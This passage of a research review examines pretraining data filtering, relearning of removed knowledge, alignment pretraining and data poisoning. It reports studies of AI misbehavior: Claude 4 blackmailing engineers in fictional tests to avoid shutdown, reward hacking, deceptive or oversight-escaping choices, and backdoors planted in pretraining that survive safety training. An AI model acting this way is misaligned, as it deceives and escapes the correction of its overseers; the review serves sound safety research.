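Something similar happened with Stable Diffusion. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* that Stanford researchers had found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION's index. LAION said it had used filters to remove illegal content before release, so the filters had missed these images. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful content much harder to produce, but the researchers found that an older version was still the most popular model for explicit imagery. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Nobody knows how much these images contributed to the models' ability to produce such material. Researchers had previously thought that the models combined what they learned from adult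 pornography with what they learned from ordinary photos of children, and Mostaque said that sexual images were removed because having both in an open model was dangerous.

The argument depends on missing knowledge being easy to add, but attackers could then add it easily too. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and for the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, this cost about $80 in computing time. If this were true of every subject, over-removal would be trivial to fix, but a strict filter would offer little protection to justify the loss. For models trained on text, findings vary widely on how much retraining it takes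 to restore filtered knowledge.

A defender of strict filtering can reply that the developer still has the harmless documents the filter removed, while the attacker has to find or write the dangerous ones. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of over $200,000 for producing the whole WMDP benchmark and its datasets, which also cover other subjects such as cybersecurity. The team infers from this that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This reply works for scarce expertise but is much weaker for protein sequences or anything else an attacker can download.

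The argument is also weaker for models that a developer keeps on its own servers. The developer can withdraw such a model, replace it or block its answers, so a filter's miss becomes permanent only if someone steals the weights.

### What developers say they prefer

In its 2022 post, OpenAI said which error it preferred to make and why. *Deep Ignorance* cites 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content. According to the paper, none of these reports gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much it removed or how it judged the result. Without a threshold or an error rate, outsiders can't tell which error a developer chose to risk.

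The British government's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited strict filtering to justify publishing weights. A developer who relies on a filter this way has a reason to keep misses low. This evidence is indirect and does not show where any particular company set its threshold.

OpenAI has also tested how much dangerous capability an outsider could add to an open model. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), its researchers trained the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let it browse the web during training, so it could look up facts it had never learned. The trained model still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

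## The view that it depends on whether documents teach facts or behavior

Wu and OpenAI were worried about different kinds of harm. Wu wanted to stop a model from writing racist essays, which almost any fluent model could do if nothing discouraged it. OpenAI wanted a model that could not draw violent or sexual images. If later training changes a model's willingness more easily than its abilities, both may have been right about the kind of harm that worried them.

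*Deep Ignorance* speculates that filtering can durably keep a model from acquiring scientific or engineering knowledge, because such knowledge is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents". It suggests that filtering does much less to prevent propensities, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without precise knowledge.

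The *Deep Ignorance* blog post gives the example of a model that hasn't learned how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. But insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model trained without any abusive pages will still have learned all the ordinary words it would need.

### The results behind the hypothesis

The hypothesis is meant to explain why filtering out biology made models resistant to a great deal of adversarial fine-tuning, while filtering out toxic text gave mixed results. *Deep Ignorance* cites two experiments on toxic or otherwise harmful text, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025). In both, models that had seen less of this text were sometimes easier to attack with hostile prompts after the researchers added safeguards.

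The *Deep Ignorance* team then ran their own attacks on Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered models did not consistently withstand fine-tuning attacks better than the unfiltered ones, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behavior.

Both earlier teams suggested that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. Li and colleagues compare this with people, who often say toxic things because they don't know all the ways a remark can be toxic. But this explanation can't hold for every kind of harm, since models trained on less text about dangerous biology were safer. *Deep Ignorance* therefore limits the explanation to behavior.

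The puzzle may come partly from how the researchers ran the experiments. The biology models had no training as assistants, and the main tests measured whether they knew the answers. The models in the toxicity experiments were much smaller, and the attacks tested whether they would do something they were supposed to avoid. A model trained without biology might also try to answer every dangerous question and get the answers wrong. A fairer comparison would be to filter biology out of one model's pretraining data and abuse out of an otherwise identical model's, then give both models the same post-training and the same attacks.

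Rathi and Radford have a different explanation, based on how easily a developer can train a filtered model to refuse. They removed medical text from pretraining and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. This worked well when they had removed individual medical words and phrases, but poorly when they had removed whole documents. They suggest that a model can learn to refuse a subject by detecting words it never trained on. Toxic text mostly uses words the model has seen in harmless contexts, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

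They tested this by checking how well a simple classifier could sort text using the models' internal activity. The classifier separated medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. It was much worse at separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers, as one would expect if all medical words looked equally unfamiliar.

On this account, the answer depends on whether the removed text has its own vocabulary, which need not correspond to whether it teaches facts or behavior. The gardening thread describes a poison-extraction method in slang and everyday words. A model that had never read such threads might still find a question about the method familiar, so refusal training could work badly even though the thread teaches a fact.

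### Four kinds of filter error

Both misses and over-removal can involve facts or behavior, which gives four cases.

| Case | Example | What a repair would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Missed document that teaches a fact | The gardening thread with the poison-extraction method | The model doesn't give out the method and, ideally, no longer knows it |
| Missed document that teaches behavior | A comment section where readers mock a religious minority | The model doesn't mock people, even when a user encourages it to |
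| Over-removal of facts | The hospital guide to nerve-agent antidotes | The model can give the right antidote and dose |
| Over-removal of examples of behavior | A transcript of a crisis-line volunteer calming a suicidal caller | The model responds to a user in crisis as well as the volunteer did |

When a filter misses a harmful fact, training the model to refuse requests for it is only a partial repair, because an error-free filter would have kept the model from learning the fact at all. This difference matters most when the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic notes in its post on filtering that unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful information completely without damaging other abilities.

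The common claim that misses are easier to repair than over-removal is based on comparing missed documents that teach behavior with over-removed documents that teach facts. It leaves out missed facts and over-removed behavior. This choice of comparison favors the claim most, because missed behavior seems easier to repair than missed facts, and over-removed facts seem harder to repair than over-removed behavior.

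With many filters, the missed documents and the wrongly removed ones both teach facts or both teach behavior. A filter for weapons text mostly misses facts about weapons and over-removes facts about medicine, chemistry and biology, so its developer needs to know whether it is harder to make a model lose a fact or to teach it one. A filter for abuse misses examples of abuse and may over-remove examples of people responding well to it. The common claim that post-training repairs missed documents more easily than over-removal fits best when an abuse filter also deletes facts, as when a word list removes pages about a person because of their name.

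### Cases that don't fit

A model that moderates a forum has to know what abuse looks like, including slurs and coded phrases. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. For developers who mainly want to detect toxicity, the paper recommends an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

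One developer may therefore see the comment section that mocks a religious minority as a harmful document the filter missed, while another sees it as useful training material. For a developer who wants a polite chatbot that can also recognize abuse, it is both. It teaches knowledge, but not the precise kind that comes from a few documents, because people express contempt in countless ways all over the web.

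Dishonesty raises the same problem. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, a LessWrong post about removing unwanted abilities from models, gives dishonesty as an example of a tendency to remove. A reader replied that the model should still understand dishonesty and notice it in users, because otherwise it might be fooled by a user who asks for dangerous instructions in the voice of a dead grandmother.

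A filter might miss a paper explaining how a developer checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. The paper teaches facts, but the danger is that the model will use them to avoid getting caught. Training the model to refuse questions about monitoring would not prevent this, because it could still act on what it knows. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out such material, along with information about honeypots, which are tests that give a model a staged opportunity to misbehave.

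*Alignment Pretraining* gives some evidence that text about AI affects behavior. The researchers described situations to base models and asked them to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developer. On one set of questions, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained without most text about AI. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

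The filter removed science fiction about evil machines as well as technical papers, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from facts. Also, these figures are for models before post-training. They show that filtering can change a tendency, which is compatible with the hypothesis if the change doesn't last.

Another reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that knowing how to code is neither a tendency nor a list of facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* replies, in effect, that most skills depend on information a developer could remove. For example, a model can't write Python without knowing its syntax.

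But as with dangerous chemistry, the information needed for a skill may be scattered across many documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents. Similarly, a model might learn to carry out cyberattacks from ordinary computer science textbooks.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that filtering gave more durable protection when it removed whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it removed simple propensities or niche scientific topics. The result for niche topics is the opposite of what we would expect if precise facts come from a small number of documents, because a filter would then have few documents to find. This is an important qualification because Casper and O'Brien,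 who also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, are two of the people who proposed the hypothesis.

One possible reason is that a model trained on the rest of a field can work out a missing fact, or learn it quickly once someone supplies it. The strict biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, so its success is better evidence for removing a lot of surrounding material than for removing only the dangerous pages. If durable protection requires removing the surrounding material, a developer can't have it without a lot of over-removal.

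Other reviews of the evidence don't quite agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. But the second finding covers more than filtering. In *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the papers the Consensus cites, adding stories about well-behaved AI systems improved behavior much more than removing text about AI did.

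These cases show that the hypothesis is only a rough guide. It doesn't work for sorting documents, because one document can teach both a fact and a behavior, and a fact can change behavior. It works better when a developer applies it to a particular result they want, such as a model that can't explain the extraction method or one that doesn't mock people. Even then, the amount of related text left in the corpus may matter more than whether the result involves a fact or a behavior. That would explain why filtering works poorly for abuse, which a model can piece together from ordinary language, and for a narrow topic when the rest of the field is still in the corpus.

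### What the three views predict

Neither Wu nor OpenAI discussed all four cases, and *Deep Ignorance* was mainly concerned with attackers, so some of these predictions extend their reasoning.

| Case | Misses are easier to repair | Over-removal is easier to repair | It depends on facts or behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | Easy: a few examples teach the model to refuse | Hard: training can't make the model forget | Hard: refusals only hide the fact, and further training brings it back |
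| Missed behavior | Easy: knowing about the behavior may even help | Hard: the model has already learned it | Fairly easy: the model may even resist the behavior better for having seen it |
| Over-removed facts | Hard: post-training has nothing to draw out | Easy: the developer trains the model on the missing documents | Hard: the model relearns the subject slowly |
| Over-removed examples of behavior | Harder than if the examples had stayed: safety training needs more data | Easy: the developer adds examples later | Possible, but the result may not withstand attacks as well |

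For over-removed facts, the first two views may not conflict, because *Filtering vs finetuning* reserves later training for behavior, whereas OpenAI was willing to train on more data. Relearning experiments can measure how much data this takes. If a filtered model recovers a subject after reading a small amount of text, OpenAI is right about this case and the hypothesis loses its main support. If recovery takes a large share of the original training, over-removal is hard to repair.

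Harmful behavior learned from documents the filter missed is the best test of OpenAI's view, because the other two views predict that post-training can deal with it. If a model learns to deceive or insult people in pretraining and still does so after ordinary post-training, those two views are wrong about the case where repair should be easiest. It also matters whether the behavior comes back when a customer fine-tunes the model on something harmless. If it does, the repair would take little work, but the developer might have to repeat it after every round of training.

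To study the over-removal of examples of behavior, researchers should compare models that were pretrained on different amounts of toxic text and then given the same safety training. If the models with less toxic text in pretraining are harder to train or easier to attack, an abuse filter has a drawback that tests of factual knowledge would not detect.

Under this hypothesis, whether one error is easier to repair than the other depends on what the filter targets. For an abuse filter, the hypothesis suggests tolerating some misses. For a weapons filter, it predicts that both errors are hard to repair, so the developer has to weigh the harm from leaving in an extraction method against the harm from removing information about an antidote.

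## Whether behavior learned in pretraining survives post-training

Researchers can test whether post-training can suppress bad behavior that a model learned from missed documents. They pretrain several models on data that differs only in how much text it contains about the behavior, give them all the same post-training, and check whether the models still behave differently. Geodesic Research did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with text about AI systems.

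### How the experiment worked

The team trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version got ordinary data and another got filtered data. The other two got ordinary data plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. One of these two got documents about AI systems that misbehave, and the other got documents about AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well. Each version cost about $35,000 to train, so the team trained each only once, and small differences between them may be due to chance.

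The filter was a word list. It removed any document containing certain terms, including the names of AI companies, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical vocabulary. Other terms counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of the remaining ones.

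The researchers accepted a lot of over-removal in order to miss very few harmful documents. They tuned their list of filter terms until it caught all 230 documents about hostile or misbehaving machines in a hand-labeled set of 529. The list also caught a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. One term that removed a document immediately was "transformer", which can mean a neural network or a piece of electrical equipment, so the filter probably deleted some pages about power lines. The filtered model is therefore a fair stand-in for one whose filter missed almost nothing, though not for one with an error-free filter.

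To measure behavior, the team wrote 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the model applies what it learned to situations the documents didn't cover.

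All four versions then went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.

| Version | Base model | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
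|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

### How much post-training repaired

After identical post-training, the biggest difference is between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents, which ended at 34% and 9% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. That shows that pretraining can have a lasting effect on behavior. But for a developer whose filter has missed some documents, the more relevant comparison is between the unfiltered and filtered models. Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 13.8 points more often. If post-training were a full repair, that gap would close. With no system prompt, it shrank to 4.1 points:

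$$\text{share repaired} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap after}}{\text{gap before}} = 1 - \frac{34.9 - 30.8}{44.7 - 30.9} = 1 - \frac{4.1}{13.8} \approx 0.70$$

The share of the gap that post-training repaired depends heavily on the prompt. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, it was 58%. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41% of the time and the filtered one 31%, so the share was only about 30%. This prompt is the closest to the base models' test, in which the model was also told that it was an AI. On the held-out questions, the shares ranged from 27% to 74%. Each model's rate of misaligned actions also varied by a point or two with the wording of the question, which matters a lot when the remaining gap is only 4 points.

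This post-training was a partial repair, but it wasn't a very good test of what post-training can do. The mixture included more than 100,000 safety conversations, but they were mostly about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, and the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and escaping oversight. The researchers also blame this mismatch for the odd result that post-training made the model with aligned documents slightly worse when it had no system prompt. A developer who knew that the filter had missed a lot of text about deceptive AI could write post-training examples against deception.

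The pipeline also had no reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B had a fuller version of the same post-training and about ten times as much base training. With no system prompt, it chose the misaligned action only 15% of the time. The two models differ in too many ways to say why, but a model can evidently score well on these questions without the team's artificial documents.

On a personality test covering narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, the filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one, perhaps because it had read so little about how an AI system is supposed to act. Post-training removed most of the differences between the model versions on this test.

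In the third and most surprising row of the table, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI ended up better behaved than the one trained without them, at 27% against 35%. One explanation is that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

However, this only happened when the bad documents were spread over all of training. The team also trained versions that saw a tenth as many of these documents, all at the end. Those base models chose the misaligned action 67% to 74% of the time, and about 45% of the time after post-training, which was worse than the unfiltered model. Documents missed in a web crawl will usually be spread throughout pretraining, which is the less harmful case. Those missed in the midtraining data may do more damage, so it could make sense to filter that data more strictly. This would also take less work, since there is far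 less of it. The researchers have no good explanation for the effect of timing, and with only one run per version, it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

### Repairing with more documents

A developer who discovers missed harmful documents after base training can also train the model further on documents about well-behaved AI. The team continued pretraining the finished unfiltered base model on 1 billion tokens, half from such documents and half from ordinary midtraining data. After the usual post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout, in more than ten times the quantity. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the rates were 9.4% and 9.3%.

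This repair used about 0.2% as many tokens as the base training. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 47%, with a larger drop on MMLU, from 53% to 47%. The result suggests that misses of this kind take little training to repair if the developer can go back to the base model. It doesn't support the claim that post-training can repair misses, because this repair wasn't done by post-training.

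Adding aligned documents throughout training also meant that the filter made little difference. The filtered model ended at 15.6% and the unfiltered one at 13.2%. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the order reversed, with the filtered model at 7.3% and the unfiltered one at 9.3%.

This result is weaker because the team wrote the documents to fit the test. The held-out questions were the same kind of question about the same kind of risk, although the team wrote no documents for them. General fiction about kind and loyal AI characters worked much less well.

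Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion about timing. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an AI assistant reacts to the preceding passage in light of a written list of principles. They trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end. Both models then had the same supervised fine-tuning.

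The test was a set of moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to decide whether to report them. The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 points less often than the model that started on them later, which did no better than a model trained without them. These models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. In a smaller pair of models, the difference was only about 4 points.

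The two experiments probably disagree because their tests differed in how closely they resembled the training documents. The late documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described almost the same situations as the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply principles to new situations. On their test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), which was closer to ordinary safety training, the model trained on the comments only late matched or beat the model trained on them from the start.

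The early comments helped with the dilemmas only when the example answers in fine-tuning had the same style and values as the comments. The benefit didn't appear with the standard answers from public datasets. A model can thus lose good behavior from pretraining during post-training even when nobody is trying to remove it, and it might lose bad behavior in the same way.

Minder and colleagues also trained a model with a conventional harm filter, which excluded the 5.5% of tokens that a classifier rated as harmful. After post-training, this model and the unfiltered one both ranked learning and creativity highest among their values, while the models with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Removing harmful text had not noticeably changed the model's priorities, so this measure showed little to repair.

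The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that the added documents could do harm, because a capable model may recognize them as fabricated and might come to distrust developers who tried to manipulate its picture of the world. The post offers no experiment, and its author calls the idea speculative. One reply was that developers could tell the model what the documents are for. Another was that developers already use artificial text for many purposes, so a model would have no particular reason to resent this kind.

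### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained copies of the model on 230,000 of Geodesic's artificial documents, about 340 million tokens. One copy was trained on documents about AI systems that behave well, another on documents about AI systems that misbehave, and a third skipped this stage.

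All three copies then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and question answering, by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that they could see the effect of the documents alone.

On Geodesic's own questions, the copy trained on aligned documents behaved best and the one trained on misaligned documents behaved worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three copies behaved much better overall.

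The team then ran seven chat-based tests. One used real conversations that tend to elicit deceptive replies, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. On five of the seven, it made little difference whether the model had been trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The aligned documents gave better results on the blackmail test, and the misaligned documents gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI safety, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly, may have made the subject more prominent to the model.

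In the last group of tests, the model worked as an agent and had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks. The direction of the results varied from test to test, and the averages for the three copies did not differ significantly.

The model read hundreds of millions of tokens about misbehaving AI and had no safety training afterwards, yet in realistic situations it behaved about as well as a model that had not read them. This is fairly reassuring for a developer worried about harmful documents that a filter missed, but discouraging for one who hopes to make up for them by adding good documents, which may have just as little effect.

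### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in model size, post-training, dose and realism of the tests, and realism is the best-supported explanation for their different results. OpenAI ran all its tests on the same three models, so the other differences can't explain why the documents affected answers to Geodesic's questions but had little effect in chat. Geodesic relied mainly on two-option questions, which its researchers call simplistic, and its 6.9-billion-parameter models could not have handled long agentic tasks. The gap between 34% and 9% might also have shrunk in realistic situations.

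But realism can't be the whole explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced blackmail in an agentic test from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AI. It also reports that improvements from documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Blackmail was also the only chat test where OpenAI's aligned documents did better than its misaligned ones. Perhaps documents help most when the test resembles a dramatic story, because a model would have learned from stories what an AI does next.

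The type of post-training probably also matters. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach models rules for assigning crews to trading ships in an invented world. They then trained the models on the task with examples where following the rules and saving money led to the same choice. After supervised fine-tuning, a model that had read about the rules followed them 34 points more often than one that hadn't, but after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing first, it sometimes quoted the rules word for word but still picked the cheaper crew. OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning could therefore explain some of the fading, although Anthropic's experience shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

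Model size seems a less likely cause. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of early training grew with model size, although they also increased the amount of data. A larger model may still show smaller differences because it behaves better to begin with. OpenAI's copies all scored so well on Geodesic's questions that their scores couldn't differ much.

How much dose matters is unclear. OpenAI and Geodesic's late repair used similar amounts of documents, 340 million and 500 million tokens. OpenAI's dose may have been far smaller as a share of all the text its model had been trained on, but the company doesn't report that total. It lists dose among the possible reasons for its negative result. Baines and colleagues varied midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the amount affected behavior less than the choice of fine-tuning examples did.

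### How little post-training it can take

Baines and colleagues also measured how easily post-training can override what a model learned from the documents. They trained their largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the rules for assigning crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples consistent with both following the rules and minimizing price. When the two conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones where the assistant broke the rules to choose a cheaper crew, the model followed the rules 13% of the time.

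They present this as bad news because they hoped documents could give a model good values that last. But if the documents had taught something harmful, it would be good news, since 164 examples would have undone most of it. Training worked less well in the other direction, where a model that had read about maximizing profit went from choosing the cheaper crew 92% of the time to 46%. The setting is also artificial. The model learned about an imaginary shipping trade in one late stage, whereas real pretraining data contains contempt or deceit in thousands of forms throughout.

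The repair changed the model's behavior but barely changed what it knew or said about itself. After the 164 examples, it could still recite the rules and still claimed to prefer them to profit, so a developer would learn very little about such a repair by asking the model about its values.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, apparently because they already associate cheating with being a bad AI. Jose and Stastny added documents to midtraining that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke well of reward hacking, but they still became broadly misaligned when they learned to do it in reinforcement learning. The documents could teach a new association but did not easily replace an old one.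 So adding documents may work least well as a repair for the associations that pretraining has taught most thoroughly.

The best evidence from a commercial model concerns Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover this situation, rather than accidentally encouraging the blackmail. Nearly all the safety training consisted of chat, but in the tests the model was acting as an agent with tools. Without guidance for that case, it fell back on what its pretraining data had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The researchers didn't train a version without science fiction, so the role of the stories is an inference.

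If the researchers are right, bad behavior from pretraining survived the full post-training of a leading commercial model. Once Anthropic knew about it, fixing it took fairly little data. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens, of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the test, but this lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. The most efficient data was less similar to the test. It consisted of 3 million tokens of conversation in which the assistant gave careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own, and it lowered the rate to around 1%.

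In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. How well a given set of examples repairs a model may therefore depend on that earlier training.

### Behavior that someone planted deliberately

Other evidence comes from security research on data poisoning, in which an outsider puts text on the web in the hope that a developer will train on it. A poisoned document that gets into the corpus is a miss, but an unusual one, because somebody designed it to have an effect. If post-training can't remove planted behavior, then it doesn't automatically remove all harmful behavior learned in pretraining, though it may still remove behavior learned from ordinary abusive text.

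Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether behavior learned in pretraining survives all the way to the finished chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. They planted four behaviors, each in a separate set of models. Three of the behaviors appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

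| Planted behavior | Needed a trigger | Survived post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the text of a private prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Preferring certain products or stating certain false facts | No | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Not measurably |

The gibberish survived post-training even when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the pretraining data. The false preferences are more like what an ordinary harmful document would cause if a filter missed it, since they needed no trigger and affected any user who asked about the subject.

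The only behavior that didn't survive was the one that safety training directly opposed. The safety examples showed the model declining harmful requests, but nothing in post-training dealt with gibberish or with the merits of different printers. This difference may not fully explain the result, because the trigger still changed the models' answers to harmful requests, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the behavior properly, in which case safety training had less to remove.

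The later paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 examples of alignment training greatly weakened a planted behavior, and that such training nearly eliminated it in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) again planted two of Zhang and colleagues' behaviors, but tested the model without any safety tuning, so it doesn't show whether they would have survived it.

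In the newest and most worrying experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in models during pretraining, then trained them as agents on clean data. The behavior survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In one setting, the largest model (4 billion parameters) took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the prompts that contained the trigger, compared with 13% for the smallest model (0.6 billion). Preference training made almost no difference, and reinforcement learning weakened the behavior slightly at most.

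The poisoned models never took the action in response to a standard set of ordinary requests, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability, so the developer in this experiment would have had no reason to write examples against the behavior. The comment section that mocks a religious minority is a much easier case, because any developer can guess that a model might have learned to mock people and can train it not to.

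## Whether later training can restore removed knowledge

When a filter has removed a hospital's guide to nerve-agent antidotes, the model lacks the doses, and the developer has to teach them to it rather than train away an unwanted behavior. Estimates of how much training this takes differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because the experiments measure different things.

### Recovery cost

The recovery cost of a filter is the smallest number of further training tokens that brings the filtered model level with an otherwise identical unfiltered model on a stated measure:

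$$R = \min\{\,n : S(\theta_n) \ge S(\theta^*)\,\}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the unfiltered model, $\theta_n$ is the filtered model after $n$ tokens of further training, and $S$ is the score, where higher is better. Dividing $R$ by the number of pretraining tokens expresses it as a share of pretraining, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare.

The measured number of tokens a model needs to recover removed knowledge is an upper limit, because a better method might need fewer. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tried a range of learning rates (how far each training step moves the model's parameters) and kept the one that let each model catch up fastest.

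The choice of $S$ matters even more, because a model can predict text on the removed subject well and still answer questions about it badly. A developer who wants a model to give doctors the right dose should care mainly about how well it answers questions.

### Relearning biology from the removed papers

*Deep Ignorance* reports the largest relearning experiment. The researchers fine-tuned their filtered models (6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens of pretraining) on 24,453 scientific papers about the subject they had removed. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens. The fine-tuning took about 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), compared with about 15,600 for the original training.

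The test was very favorable to relearning because the exam questions came from the same collection of papers as the training data. The filtered models' scores rose, but according to the *Deep Ignorance* blog post, they were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model after training. So recovering the unfiltered model's performance on this exam with this method takes more than 305 million tokens, though how many more is unknown.

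The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the filtered models scored low because they had less practice with exam questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents (36 million tokens), after removing any that might teach the missing biology. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% on the biothreat questions and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap stayed at nearly 10 points. Practice at answering questions did not supply the missing facts, which suggests that ordinary post-training may not repair over-removal.

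Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers didn't change their biothreat scores. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The results probably differed because the circuit-broken model still had the knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

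Exam scores can also rise without the model learning anything true. In another experiment, the *Deep Ignorance* team tried to make filtered models more ignorant by training them on biology papers that Claude had rewritten to be full of errors. The models' scores on the biothreat questions often went up instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models to guess. The original exam was known to be vulnerable to guessing, since always picking the longest answer gets 46%, and three other models could answer 32% of the questions correctly from the options alone. The team removed those questions from its main multiple-choice test, but evidently some clues remained. A developer checking a repair should therefore ask the model for the antidote and the dose without offering any options.

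### How much medicine a filtered model loses

For their medical experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents (document filtering) with hiding only the medical words and phrases (token filtering).

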